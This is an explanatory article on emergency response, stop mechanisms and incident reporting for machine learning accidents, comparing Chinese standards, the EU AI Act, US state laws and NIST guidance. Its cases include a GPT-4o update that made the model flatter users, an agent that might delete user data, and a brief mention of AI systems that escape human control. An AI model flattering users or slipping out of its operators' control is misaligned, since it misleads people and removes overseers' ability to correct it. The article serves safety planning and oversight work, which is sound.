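# Emergency response and manual intervention requirements for accidents caused by machine learning systems

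## What counts as an accident and what a response must do

Emergency response and manual intervention requirements are rules that oblige an organisation running a machine learning system to prepare for harm the system may cause. They appear in laws, technical standards and regulators' guidance, and most of them ask for a written plan, people who can step in, and a working way to stop the system. Some governments now include these accidents in general disaster planning. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

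A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers run a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs on example data are good enough. They then use the resulting system to rank videos, score loan applications, steer cars or answer questions. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it take actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

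Three questions apply to any such system: what must be ready before an accident, how the organisation shows that its preparations work, and whether people can stop the system once it is running. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, a company may have an excellent plan and pass an audit of it, yet find during an accident that nobody can reach the off switch.

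### Accidents, near misses, operators and developers

An accident is an event in which a machine learning system's behaviour causes harm or, in a near miss, comes close to causing it. Official texts usually use the term "incident" and define it differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The paper classes near misses as "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. A reporting duty that covers only incidents therefore lets operators leave near misses unreported, even though these offer lessons without harm having occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting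 Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, lists the choices that designers of a reporting system must make, including how far a risk must have materialised to be covered.

The harm need not be physical. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm under health and financial loss under property, which brings in software that controls no physical equipment. Suppose a video service's recommender, the program that picks what each user sees next, is tuned to maximise viewing time. A depressed teenager watches clips about self-harm to the end, and the recommender serves more of them. Or suppose a bank trains a scoring model on its own past lending decisions, and the model gives lower scores to applicants from districts where the bank used to refuse loans, most of whom belong to one ethnic group. In both examples the software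 keeps running normally, and the engineers may see only good performance metrics.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes the incident and reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Manual intervention means any action by a person that changes, overrides, pauses or replaces what the system is doing. In this case, the intervention was the assistant's answer, which set a stopped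 car moving.

Companies and local governments across China adopted the open-source agent OpenClaw in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that CNCERT, the country's computer emergency team, warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and accidentally delete all of a user's emails or core production data.

How an organisation can respond to an accident depends on whether it controls the model. The operator runs the system or offers a service built on it, and the developer is the organisation that made the model. Waymo is both. A clinic that puts a chatbot on its website using another company's model is only an operator. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists different options for operators and providers. An operator can disable the application, cut off a compromised connection, or call the model's provider. The provider can retrain the model,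 restrict what an agent may do, or carry out a rollback, which means returning to an earlier version that it believes is safe. The clinic can therefore switch the chatbot off but cannot change the model itself. If it does switch the chatbot off, it needs a fallback, such as a manual process or a simpler system, so that patients who relied on the chatbot still get help.

Chinese rules are prominent in this field, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), an English translation of a Chinese national standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly uses "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. The standard's own drafters had used "security" in their English title. The word is also ambiguous in GB/T 42888-2023, the Chinese standard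 for assessing machine learning algorithms, and in the 2025 Chinese guide on generative AI emergencies. A "security incident" in these texts can therefore be an accident that involves no attacker.

American usage tends the other way. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US standards institute NIST, uses a statutory definition based on threats to the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. All its examples involve an attacker. The recommender in the example above has no attacker, and its data are intact, confidential and available. A team that sorts events by those categories will probably file the case under "other" or not file it at all.

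### Why these accidents are hard to diagnose and correct

When ordinary software fails, responders replay what happened, trace the fault to a piece of code, patch it, and run the same input again to check the repair. Microsoft, in a post on its security blog about incident response for AI, argues that machine learning breaks this routine at nearly every step. There is no faulty line to find. The behaviour sits in the weights, and any one behaviour may depend on a great many of them, along with the user's wording and whatever documents the system has retrieved. Engineers can retrain the model, put a filter around it or return to an old version, but none of these is a repair in the sense that a patch is. With generative models the replay itself is unreliable, because the same prompt may give a different output tomorrow. (That last point applies less to scoring models, which usually return the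 same score for the same input. Their failures replay perfectly well; they just don't lead back to a line of code.)

The best-documented example of an uncertain cause is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, after which the model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery, but it called this an early assessment and used the words "may have". OpenAI had already withdrawn the update when it published this assessment.

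Containment is action that keeps an accident from growing before anyone knows its cause. Microsoft advises containing the accident first and investigating in parallel, since the investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without ever isolating one defect. A companion guide, Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, states that responders should be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, whether or not they understand it yet. A plan that requires a diagnosis before responders can stop the system may therefore delay containment indefinitely.

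Someone has to notice an accident before anyone can contain it, and a harmful system can appear to be working normally. OpenAI's automated evaluations of the April update were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and launched the update on the basis of the quantitative results. Conventional monitoring would not have caught the problem either, because it tracks things like network traffic and logins. As Microsoft points out, the signs of an AI accident are odd patterns in the output or a rise in user complaints, and an organisation that doesn't measure these may first hear of its accident on social media. By then, a gap in a safety filter may have let through thousands of harmful outputs. Where privacy settings keep logs to a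 minimum, the operator may also be unable to establish what a user saw.

Corrections are also difficult to check. Waymo found a software fault that let its cars drive on after slowing or stopping for a school bus, and updated the software on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. Austin's school district told Fox Business, in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, that a further violation on 1 December showed the changes had not resolved the problem. Both could be right, because human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's cars could still do so occasionally but at a lower rate. Settling the matter would require counting how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many they stopped for.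 The January case is even harder to assess because a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer before the violation. As of March 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

Shutting down a chatbot stops its harmful replies, but shutting down an agent does not restore the files it deleted or recall the emails it sent, and a job it scheduled earlier may still run. *AIR* (2026), a framework for incident response in language-model agents, therefore goes beyond detection and builds containment, recovery and measures against recurrence into the loop in which the agent works. Shutdown, the ending of a system's operation, is only part of the response. The aim is a safe state, in which the stopped system and whatever depends on it do no further harm. A driverless car that has shut down on a railway crossing, for example, is not in a safe state.

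### The four phases of a response

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency handling into four phases, which are prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Authorities have used this scheme for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics, and Zhang and colleagues report that the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards has adopted it for generative AI. Put more simply, the phases are preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and review, and the ChatGPT episode went through all four in about a week.

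Preparation is whatever an organisation has in place beforehand. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o it could restore, but no test for the behaviour that went wrong. Monitoring began when the rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. The response began late that night, when they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. OpenAI published its review on 2 May and promised to treat problems of model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

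OpenAI needed those 24 hours even though it was both developer and operator, had the old version available, and had already decided to act. An operator that must first persuade a supplier will probably be slower. Sometimes a narrower measure is enough. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after a content problem and left the rest of the product running.

Zhang and colleagues compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes and response to fire escapes, and say they are more interested in prevention. Requirements for manual intervention and shutdown are part of response. They matter when prevention fails, but an operator has to build the means to meet them during the preparation phase.

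Western guides divide the same work slightly differently. NIST's older cycle had four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The cycle is still popular. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, has five phases because it separates containment from eradication and recovery, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies the cycle to AI systems that have escaped human control. NIST replaced the cycle in April 2025. According to Nelson and colleagues, it dated from a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and organisations should often share what they learn immediately instead of waiting until the end. This seems right for machine learning, where the phases work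 better as a list of jobs to assign than as a timetable. Waymo was still receiving reports of new violations after it had sent out its correction, so monitoring, response and review were all happening at once.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Much of the law on AI accidents concerns reporting them, which is easily confused with responding to them. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) explains the differences. The brief was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

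Information sharing is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments about dangers that may not have hurt anyone yet. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share what they learn about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Incident reporting is a one-way notice from a company to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the harm and recovering from it in real time, and it falls mainly to the affected company's technical, legal and security staff.

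The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, arguing that a very broad duty to report makes serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. This argument has some merit, but the Forum's members are also the companies that would have to file the reports. Under voluntary sharing, companies disclose only what they choose to. In Austin, the school district had cameras on its buses and reported the violations itself. Outsiders rarely observe a scoring model's near misses in this way.

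The Forum's warning about deadlines is harder to dispute. A rule that requires a finished analysis of the cause within days will produce unreliable reports, and with machine learning systems a finished analysis may never exist. The Forum adds that a duty to report incidents does not by itself give an organisation the capacity to respond to them. Waymo notified the US road safety regulator on 10 December 2025 of a recall to update software in 3,067 vehicles, but a month later the car in Austin drove past the school bus.

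## What standards and laws require an operator to have ready

Most recent AI laws require companies to report accidents. Fewer require them to have a plan, trained staff or a working way to stop the system ready, and some of the most detailed requirements of this kind are in voluntary standards. These laws and standards can be compared by whom they apply to, what must be in place before an accident, whether a person must be able to stop the system, how soon the organisation must report, and whether they have legal force.

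### GB/T 42888-2023, China's standard for machine learning algorithms

GB/T 42888-2023 is unusually broad because it covers machine learning in general, from ranking videos to generating text. China's market regulator and its standards administration issued it in August 2023, and it took effect on 1 March 2024. The "T" in the number marks it as a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. *Information security technology* (2023), its catalogue entry at the bookseller ChineseStandard.net, also lists it as recommended.

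The standard still carries some weight, because Chinese regulations require companies to assess their algorithms but leave much of the method open. Pan, in *算”无遗“策*, a commentary on Chinese algorithm law, traces the standard to the regulations on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media, and considers it a useful reference for companies setting up their own reviews. The standard's scope statement also offers it as a reference for regulators' assessments, so an operator that skips it may still be assessed against it.

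Code of China's *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023) defines an "algorithm provider" broadly, as any organisation that uses machine learning to implement specific functions. It divides these organisations into technology providers, which develop and supply the algorithm, and service providers, which use it in a service, usually during the "deployment and running" stage of the life cycle. Service providers are therefore roughly the operators.

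The document follows this split, with chapter 5 covering algorithm technology and chapter 6 covering algorithm services. Both chapters list security requirements and then the methods for assessing them, so each requirement should come with a way to check it. Chapter 7 sets out the assessment process, from preparation to the final report. Pan adds that the requirements have two levels, "basic" and "enhanced".

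Most of the detail on running services seems to be in the annexes. In ChineseStandard.net's contents list, the requirements for services and the methods for assessing them both start on page 9, so the requirements take up a page at most. Two annexes on "algorithmic recommendation services" fill about half of the document, one with requirements and the other with assessment methods. Both are normative, which means they are part of what the standard requires. "Recommendation" here covers five types of algorithm, which provide information to users by generating content, pushing personalised items, ranking, searching and filtering, or making scheduling decisions. It therefore includes chatbots and the software that assigns drivers to passengers.

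None of the standard's headings mentions emergency response, accident handling or manual intervention. Any clauses on these subjects would be in the text of the chapters and annexes, most likely in the annex of requirements for recommendation services, because it concerns systems already running. The free English previews stop after the definitions and the contents list. A full translation costs $465 from one seller and $649 from the other.

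Two descriptions of the 2021 draft of GB/T 42888 do not mention accidents without an attacker. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Security specifications and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*, which says the public consultation ran from 4 August to 2 October 2021, describes safety measures for the design and development of algorithms. The introduction to CSET's translation of the draft, *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021), describes guidelines for developers and procedures for assessing how susceptible algorithms are to cyberattacks. These descriptions are weak evidence about the final text, which came two years later under a different title, so an operator that wants to base an emergency plan on GB/T 42888 needs to read its clauses.

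### Two industry standards that build on it

In November 2025, two Chinese associations published voluntary standards that cite GB/T 42888 as a document their users must also apply. These standards are much more specific than the headings above and show what Chinese engineers and companies think an operator should have ready, though they do not prove what the national standard contains.

The Internet Society of China's *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (2025) addresses platform companies, some of which, including Alibaba and the video service Kuaishou, helped draft it. Like other Chinese standards, it distinguishes between *ying* ("shall") and *yi* ("should"). Platforms shall have an emergency response mechanism, a grading scheme for accidents, and an emergency specialist or someone in a similar post. They shall also manage releases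 so that they can roll back a faulty version or take it offline. The specification only recommends that they have an alarm that notifies the responsible managers and that they look for the cause afterwards, so an operator could comply without doing either.

Platforms must grade accidents by their effect on national security, social order, economic development and the public interest. An accident in which a recommender harms one depressed teenager would therefore probably get a low grade, however serious the harm. The standard also sets no deadline for reporting accidents to a regulator.

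The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025) comes closest to requiring a working emergency stop. For generative systems, it requires an organisation to verify that an emergency interruption is effective when the model produces harmful or wrong content. Assessors check this by simulating such a case and confirming that the interruption takes effect promptly. GB/T 42888 pairs requirements with checks in the same way.

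For systems that classify or score, the same standard requires an emergency plan for possible risk events at the design stage, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and a rollback function that can restore a safe state after a bad update. It doesn't require a way to interrupt these systems, so, taken literally, it lets a bank run a scoring model without an emergency stop. For generative systems such as chatbots, it requires interruption but not rollback. It's hard to see a reason for this difference, which may be a drafting accident, and a sensible operator would have both functions.

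The Sichuan standard grades a system's security by how often attacks succeed, how often the model refuses to answer, how closely someone can copy it, and how many queries an attack takes. The grade does not depend on whether an operator can stop the system. In the worked example, a text model gets the highest grade for its refusals and its resistance to copying, without any attempt to stop it.

### Binding Chinese rules and the standard for generative AI

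China has legally binding regulations, but they cover accidents only briefly. The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions took effect on 1 March 2022. The internet regulator was originally going to administer them, and the final version added other ministries (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, *Translation*). Article 7 requires companies that provide recommendation services to have management systems and technical measures for handling security incidents, among other things, but leaves the content of those systems to the company.

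The clearest legal duty to stop something applies to illegal or harmful content. As Pan summarises the regulations, a provider that discovers such content must act, and the possible measures include keeping records, preventing its spread, suspending the service, retraining the model and reporting to the authorities. This would cover a chatbot that produces banned material. It fits poorly when the output is a credit score, or when each item is lawful but the selection causes harm, as when a recommender shows one sad clip after another.

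Pan also points to China's 2023 trial measures on ethics review, which require committees reviewing research that involves algorithms to consider whether the plan for handling emergencies is reasonable. Reviewers therefore consider emergency plans before a system exists, but only for the research activities that the measures cover.

The interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, go further by requiring a security assessment before launch from any public service that can shape opinion or mobilise people. GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, supplies the criteria. It is again a recommended standard, but the introduction in CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), states that it supports registration, testing and evaluation. A provider that needs to pass the assessment therefore has a strong practical reason to follow the standard.

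The standard requires providers to establish "model emergency management measures" and to deal promptly with safety problems that monitoring reveals, but it does not define those measures. Zhang and colleagues describe it as requiring mechanisms for rapid response to emergencies, which suggests more detail than the clause contains. The separate Chinese guide on generative AI emergencies is much more detailed and sets out four severity levels, but it is not binding.

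Other clauses of GB/T 45654 require parts of a response without calling them that. Providers must employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and those staff must collect and analyse complaints. Providers must open at least one channel for complaints and set their own time limit for handling them. They must back up data, models, frameworks and tools and have a strategy for restoring them, which gives them something to roll back to. They must also have a mechanism for reassessing safety after an important update. OpenAI would have met the backup requirement during the flattery episode of April 2025.

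No clause in the standard requires that a person be able to stop the model, and none sets a deadline for reporting an accident. The standard does require providers to suspend service to users who repeatedly enter illegal content, but the model keeps running. The stated focus of the backup clause is business continuity, which gives providers a reason to restore service quickly, though quick restoration isn't always safe.

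The standard sets no time limit, although it gives figures for other requirements. A provider must let users switch off the use of their inputs for training, and the standard's example of a convenient method takes no more than four clicks. At least 90 per cent of sampled outputs must be free of the 31 listed risks. The reference methods call for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. A service can comply while up to a tenth of its answers to test questions contain a listed risk, so much depends on what happens after launch, for which the standard gives no figures.

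Enforcement is uncertain as well. In its introduction, CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Jia wrote in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that a February 2024 technical document from which the standard grew was not mandatory, and that its effect depended on how regulators, companies and outside assessors understood and used it.

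More recent Chinese guidance is more explicit about human control. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, summarises an ethics guideline, TC260-005, under which service providers should establish emergency intervention mechanisms. China Daily reported in May 2026 on a guideline with similar wording, which calls for human control, emergency response and intervention "at key stages". These statements set a general direction but are not specific enough for an engineer to build a stop mechanism or for an assessor to fail one.

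### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has the most developed legal requirement for a way to stop a system. It calls the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market the "provider", and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". The deployer is usually the operator.

The relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, marking exams, assessing people's creditworthiness and keeping critical infrastructure safe, as well as AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The bank's scoring model would count as high-risk, but the video service's recommender would not. Cars fall mostly under the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules.

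Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must build the means of oversight into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and decide not to use it. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

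For software without moving parts, the meaning of "safe state" is not obvious. Suppose a bank stops its scoring model with 2,000 applications in the queue. If the surrounding software treats a missing score as a refusal, stopping the model replaces one harm with another, because all of those applicants are refused. A safe state would presumably send the applications to a loan officer or hold them. The Act does not define "safe state", and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers considerable room to argue that a particular system needs less.

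Article 26 requires deployers themselves to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who needs a director's permission to stop the system does not have the necessary authority. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay, even if it has not yet diagnosed the problem.

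Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider its system in breach of the Act must immediately correct it, withdraw it from the market, disable it or recall it, as the case requires. Supervisory authorities can also order these steps, but the provider must act without waiting for an order.

Article 73 requires providers to report any "serious incident", meaning one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses but could include a discriminatory scoring model, because it covers fundamental rights. The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the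 incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

The Act allows an incomplete first report, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry about rushed analysis. While investigating, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes unless it has first informed the authorities. Retraining a model to see whether the fault disappears is such an alteration, so responders could easily break this rule by accident. The rule concerns investigation and should not stop anyone from containing an accident, but the two are hard to separate when a rollback is also the quickest experiment. It is safer to save a copy of the model, its configuration and its logs before changing anything. The Internet Society of China's sample procedure follows the same order, with responders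 sealing the data and the algorithm before they look for the fault and repair it.

Hardly any of this applies yet. The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. The delay covers Articles 14, 20 and 26. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have also been postponed, so it will have little effect before December 2027. A European bank that runs a scoring model in December 2026 therefore has no duty under the AI Act to be able to stop it, though banking or data protection law may still impose requirements.

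### Reporting times in the EU's Code of Practice

Duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", started earlier, in August 2025. Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days for these reports. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Code is voluntary, but a developer may use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and one that does not sign must show equivalent compliance in another way.

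Under the Code, signatories report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Zhang and colleagues think this principle and the severity-based deadlines will encourage companies to share information quickly. They may, but company lawyers will know that a report can still be damaging.

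The Code deals with preparation mostly in terms of dangerous capabilities. Developers write a safety framework with tiers of risk and define "trigger points" for further evaluation, such as a given amount of training or a wider release. If a model's risks become unacceptable, they may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it. One of the four risks the Code singles out is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The Code has developers assess this risk but doesn't prescribe a stop procedure like the one in Article 14.

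All of these duties fall on developers. A clinic that uses such a model in its chatbot has no duties under the Code and depends on what its supplier decides to pass on.

### State laws and voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but two states have passed AI laws of their own. According to Zhang and colleagues, a December 2025 executive order generally cannot override such state laws without an act of Congress.

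California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A frontier developer is one that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large one also has annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The company therefore needs a response plan, but it decides what the plan contains.

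Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must report it within 24 hours to an authority that can act on the danger, such as the police. Zhang and colleagues value this shorter limit because it could let the state respond quickly to an emergency. In the EU, by contrast, a report after ten or 15 days mainly serves investigation. The 24-hour notice is useful for an emergency response only if the company already knows what the danger is and whom it threatens.

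New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will apply from January 2027. Once it does, large developers will likewise have to publish and implement a framework that describes in detail how they evaluate catastrophic risk from misuse or loss of control, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that operates in both states will have to assess each incident under two definitions.

Neither law would have applied to most of the accidents described so far. The school bus in Austin, the bank's scoring model and the clinic's chatbot each involve an operator that is not a frontier developer or harm well short of catastrophe, which in these laws means dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

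For ordinary operators, the main American text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Item Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. The organisation should assign responsibility for these mechanisms and make sure people understand it. Another item covers monitoring after deployment, including plans for incident response, recovery and taking a system out of service.

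Manage 2.4 is better than some longer texts. It covers scoring models as well as chatbots, applies to operators, and requires a named responsibility alongside the mechanism. Its weakness is that the trigger, outcomes "inconsistent with intended use", depends on how carefully the company described that use. The recommender in the earlier example was meant to maximise viewing time, and it did, so the harm to a teenager may not count. An operator that adopts the item would do well to write down the outcomes it will not accept, along with the system's purpose.

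### The requirements side by side

| Text | Who must act | What must exist | Must a person be able to stop the system? | Time to report | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 42888-2023 | Developers and operators of machine learning | Security measures, each with an assessment method | Not in the headings; clauses not in the free English previews | Not in the headings | Recommended; in force since March 2024 |
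| Internet Society of China | Platform companies | Response mechanism, accident grades, emergency specialist | Yes, by rollback or taking a version offline | None | Voluntary |
| Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association | Organisations that use AI algorithms | Emergency plan; rollback for scoring systems | Yes for generative systems, through a tested interruption | None | Voluntary |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of generative AI services | Emergency measures, monitoring staff, backups | No | None | Recommended, but supports registration |
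| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers | Human oversight; duties to correct, suspend and withdraw | Yes, with a halt in a safe state | 2, 10 or 15 days | Binding, but mostly postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Safety framework with risk tiers | No set procedure; restriction or withdrawal if risks are unacceptable | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
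| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Published framework (large developers) | No | 24 hours if danger is imminent, otherwise 15 days | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Published framework | No | 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that uses AI | Assigned responsibilities, response and recovery plans | Yes, by disengaging or deactivating it | None | Voluntary |

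As of December 2026, the texts in the table that clearly call for a stop are voluntary or postponed, while the American state law already in force covers frameworks and reports.

### What the texts leave open

None of these texts sets a maximum time for stopping a system, except possibly GB/T 42888, whose previews omit some clauses. The Sichuan standard requires an interruption to take effect promptly and the AI Act requires a "stop", but neither gives a figure. OpenAI's 24-hour rollback would not have breached a limit in any of them, and Microsoft's 60-minute target for containment is a vendor's advice. A single legal limit may not suit every system, since a car needs a limit in seconds, while a model that scores loan applications overnight can probably wait for staff to find the right person. A law could instead require each operator to set its own limit and meet it, as GB/T 45654 already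 does for complaints.

Reporting deadlines are specific lengths of time, but they generally start when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, so a company that monitors badly has longer to report than one that monitors well. A scoring model might disadvantage one district for years without triggering any deadline.

The texts also cover little of what happens in the hours after a stop. Apart from the words "safe state" in the AI Act, they do not address jobs that a stopped agent has already scheduled. They do not require a fallback that can handle the system's workload, so a hospital or bank could comply with a stop that its staff would be afraid to use. They are also vague about when an operator may restart a system. GB/T 45654 requires a mechanism for a new safety assessment after important updates, but reverting to an earlier model is not clearly an update, and the earlier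 model may have had the same fault.

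## How an accident handling procedure is written

A handling procedure is a written plan that specifies who does what, in what order and how fast, once someone suspects an accident. A full procedure starts with a trigger, a first assessment, a severity level and a named decision maker. It then covers saving evidence, containment and notification, and ends with diagnosis, recovery, return to service and a review.

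An online retailer runs a customer service agent, a language model that reads order records and pays refunds without human approval. It pays about 40 refunds a minute, day and night, at $50 each. Normally 2 per cent of them are wrong, meaning the customer had no right to the money. At 09:00 one morning an employee loads a new version of the returns policy, and the share of wrong refunds jumps to 30 per cent. The retailer is now paying $600 a minute by mistake, or $36,000 an hour.

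### The Chinese guide of September 2025

The fullest official model for such a plan is the emergency response guide for generative AI services from TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards. The committee adopted it on 15 September 2025 to help providers carry out the interim measures for generative AI, and also meant it for government response departments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, providers should prepare a response strategy, a detailed management plan, and separate measures for each category and level of incident. They should also form a response team, train it regularly and hold drills. For technical preparation, they should set up a knowledge base of known risks, keyword lists and secure settings, then add automatic alerts in the monitoring phase.

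Once an incident begins, the team assesses it and decides what to do, activates the plan, investigates, handles the incident, restores the service and tests it. Following these steps in strict order would delay containment, because investigation comes before handling. The December 2024 draft supports a looser reading. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*, the team evaluates the incident, activates the plan and acts immediately to limit the impact. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) adds that the draft's responses included suspending the service. One of its case studies concerned a system that gave out misleading medical information.

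The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, which Zhang and colleagues trace to GB/T 20986-2023, China's standard for classifying network security incidents. The standard's categories are malicious software, network attacks, data security, information content, equipment failure, breaches of operating rules, security weaknesses, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and "other". LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) gives content, data and attacks as examples, and notes that the detailed measures for the preparation stage also come from an older national standard, GB/T 20985.1-2017.

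Like the recommender under NIST's definition, the refund agent fits these categories poorly, and its case would probably end up under "abnormal behaviour" or "other". Google's trust and safety staff use a simpler scheme that fits better. Kumakaw's slides on generative AI incidents, *Expect the unexpected*, separate cybersecurity incidents from "AI incidents", which concern the model's output and logic. The slides list an agent that draws a wrong inference and then acts on it among the emerging risks. Because the guide ties the prepared measures to the category, a team that picks the wrong category may open a plan meant for cyberattacks.

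### Trigger and first assessment

The trigger is the observation or measured limit that starts the procedure. An alarm on refunds per minute would be the easiest to build, but it would fail here because the agent is still paying 40 a minute. Detecting the change requires comparing refunds with orders.

Suppose employees check 20 random refunds every ten minutes and raise the alarm if they find at least four errors. If 30 per cent of refunds are wrong, a sample will contain at least four errors about nine times in ten. At the usual error rate of 2 per cent, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in 12 days. Lowering the limit to three errors would catch the fault in 96 per cent of samples, but it would also cause about one false alarm a day, and staff would soon stop believing the alarms. The higher limit therefore seems better, although each sample that misses the fault will cost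 another $6,000 in the ten minutes before the next check.

Whoever receives the alarm then assesses whether the problem is real, whether it is still going on, and how fast it is growing. This first assessment should take minutes, and the cause can be investigated later. In the refund case, the responder can answer the first question by comparing the suspicious refunds with the order records, and the other two by looking at the payment ledger.

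### Severity levels

An accident's severity level determines how quickly it must be escalated and how high. The 2024 draft of the TC260 guide has four levels: particularly severe, severe, moderate and general. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the final version grades accidents by the importance of the affected services and data, the seriousness of business losses and the level of social harm.

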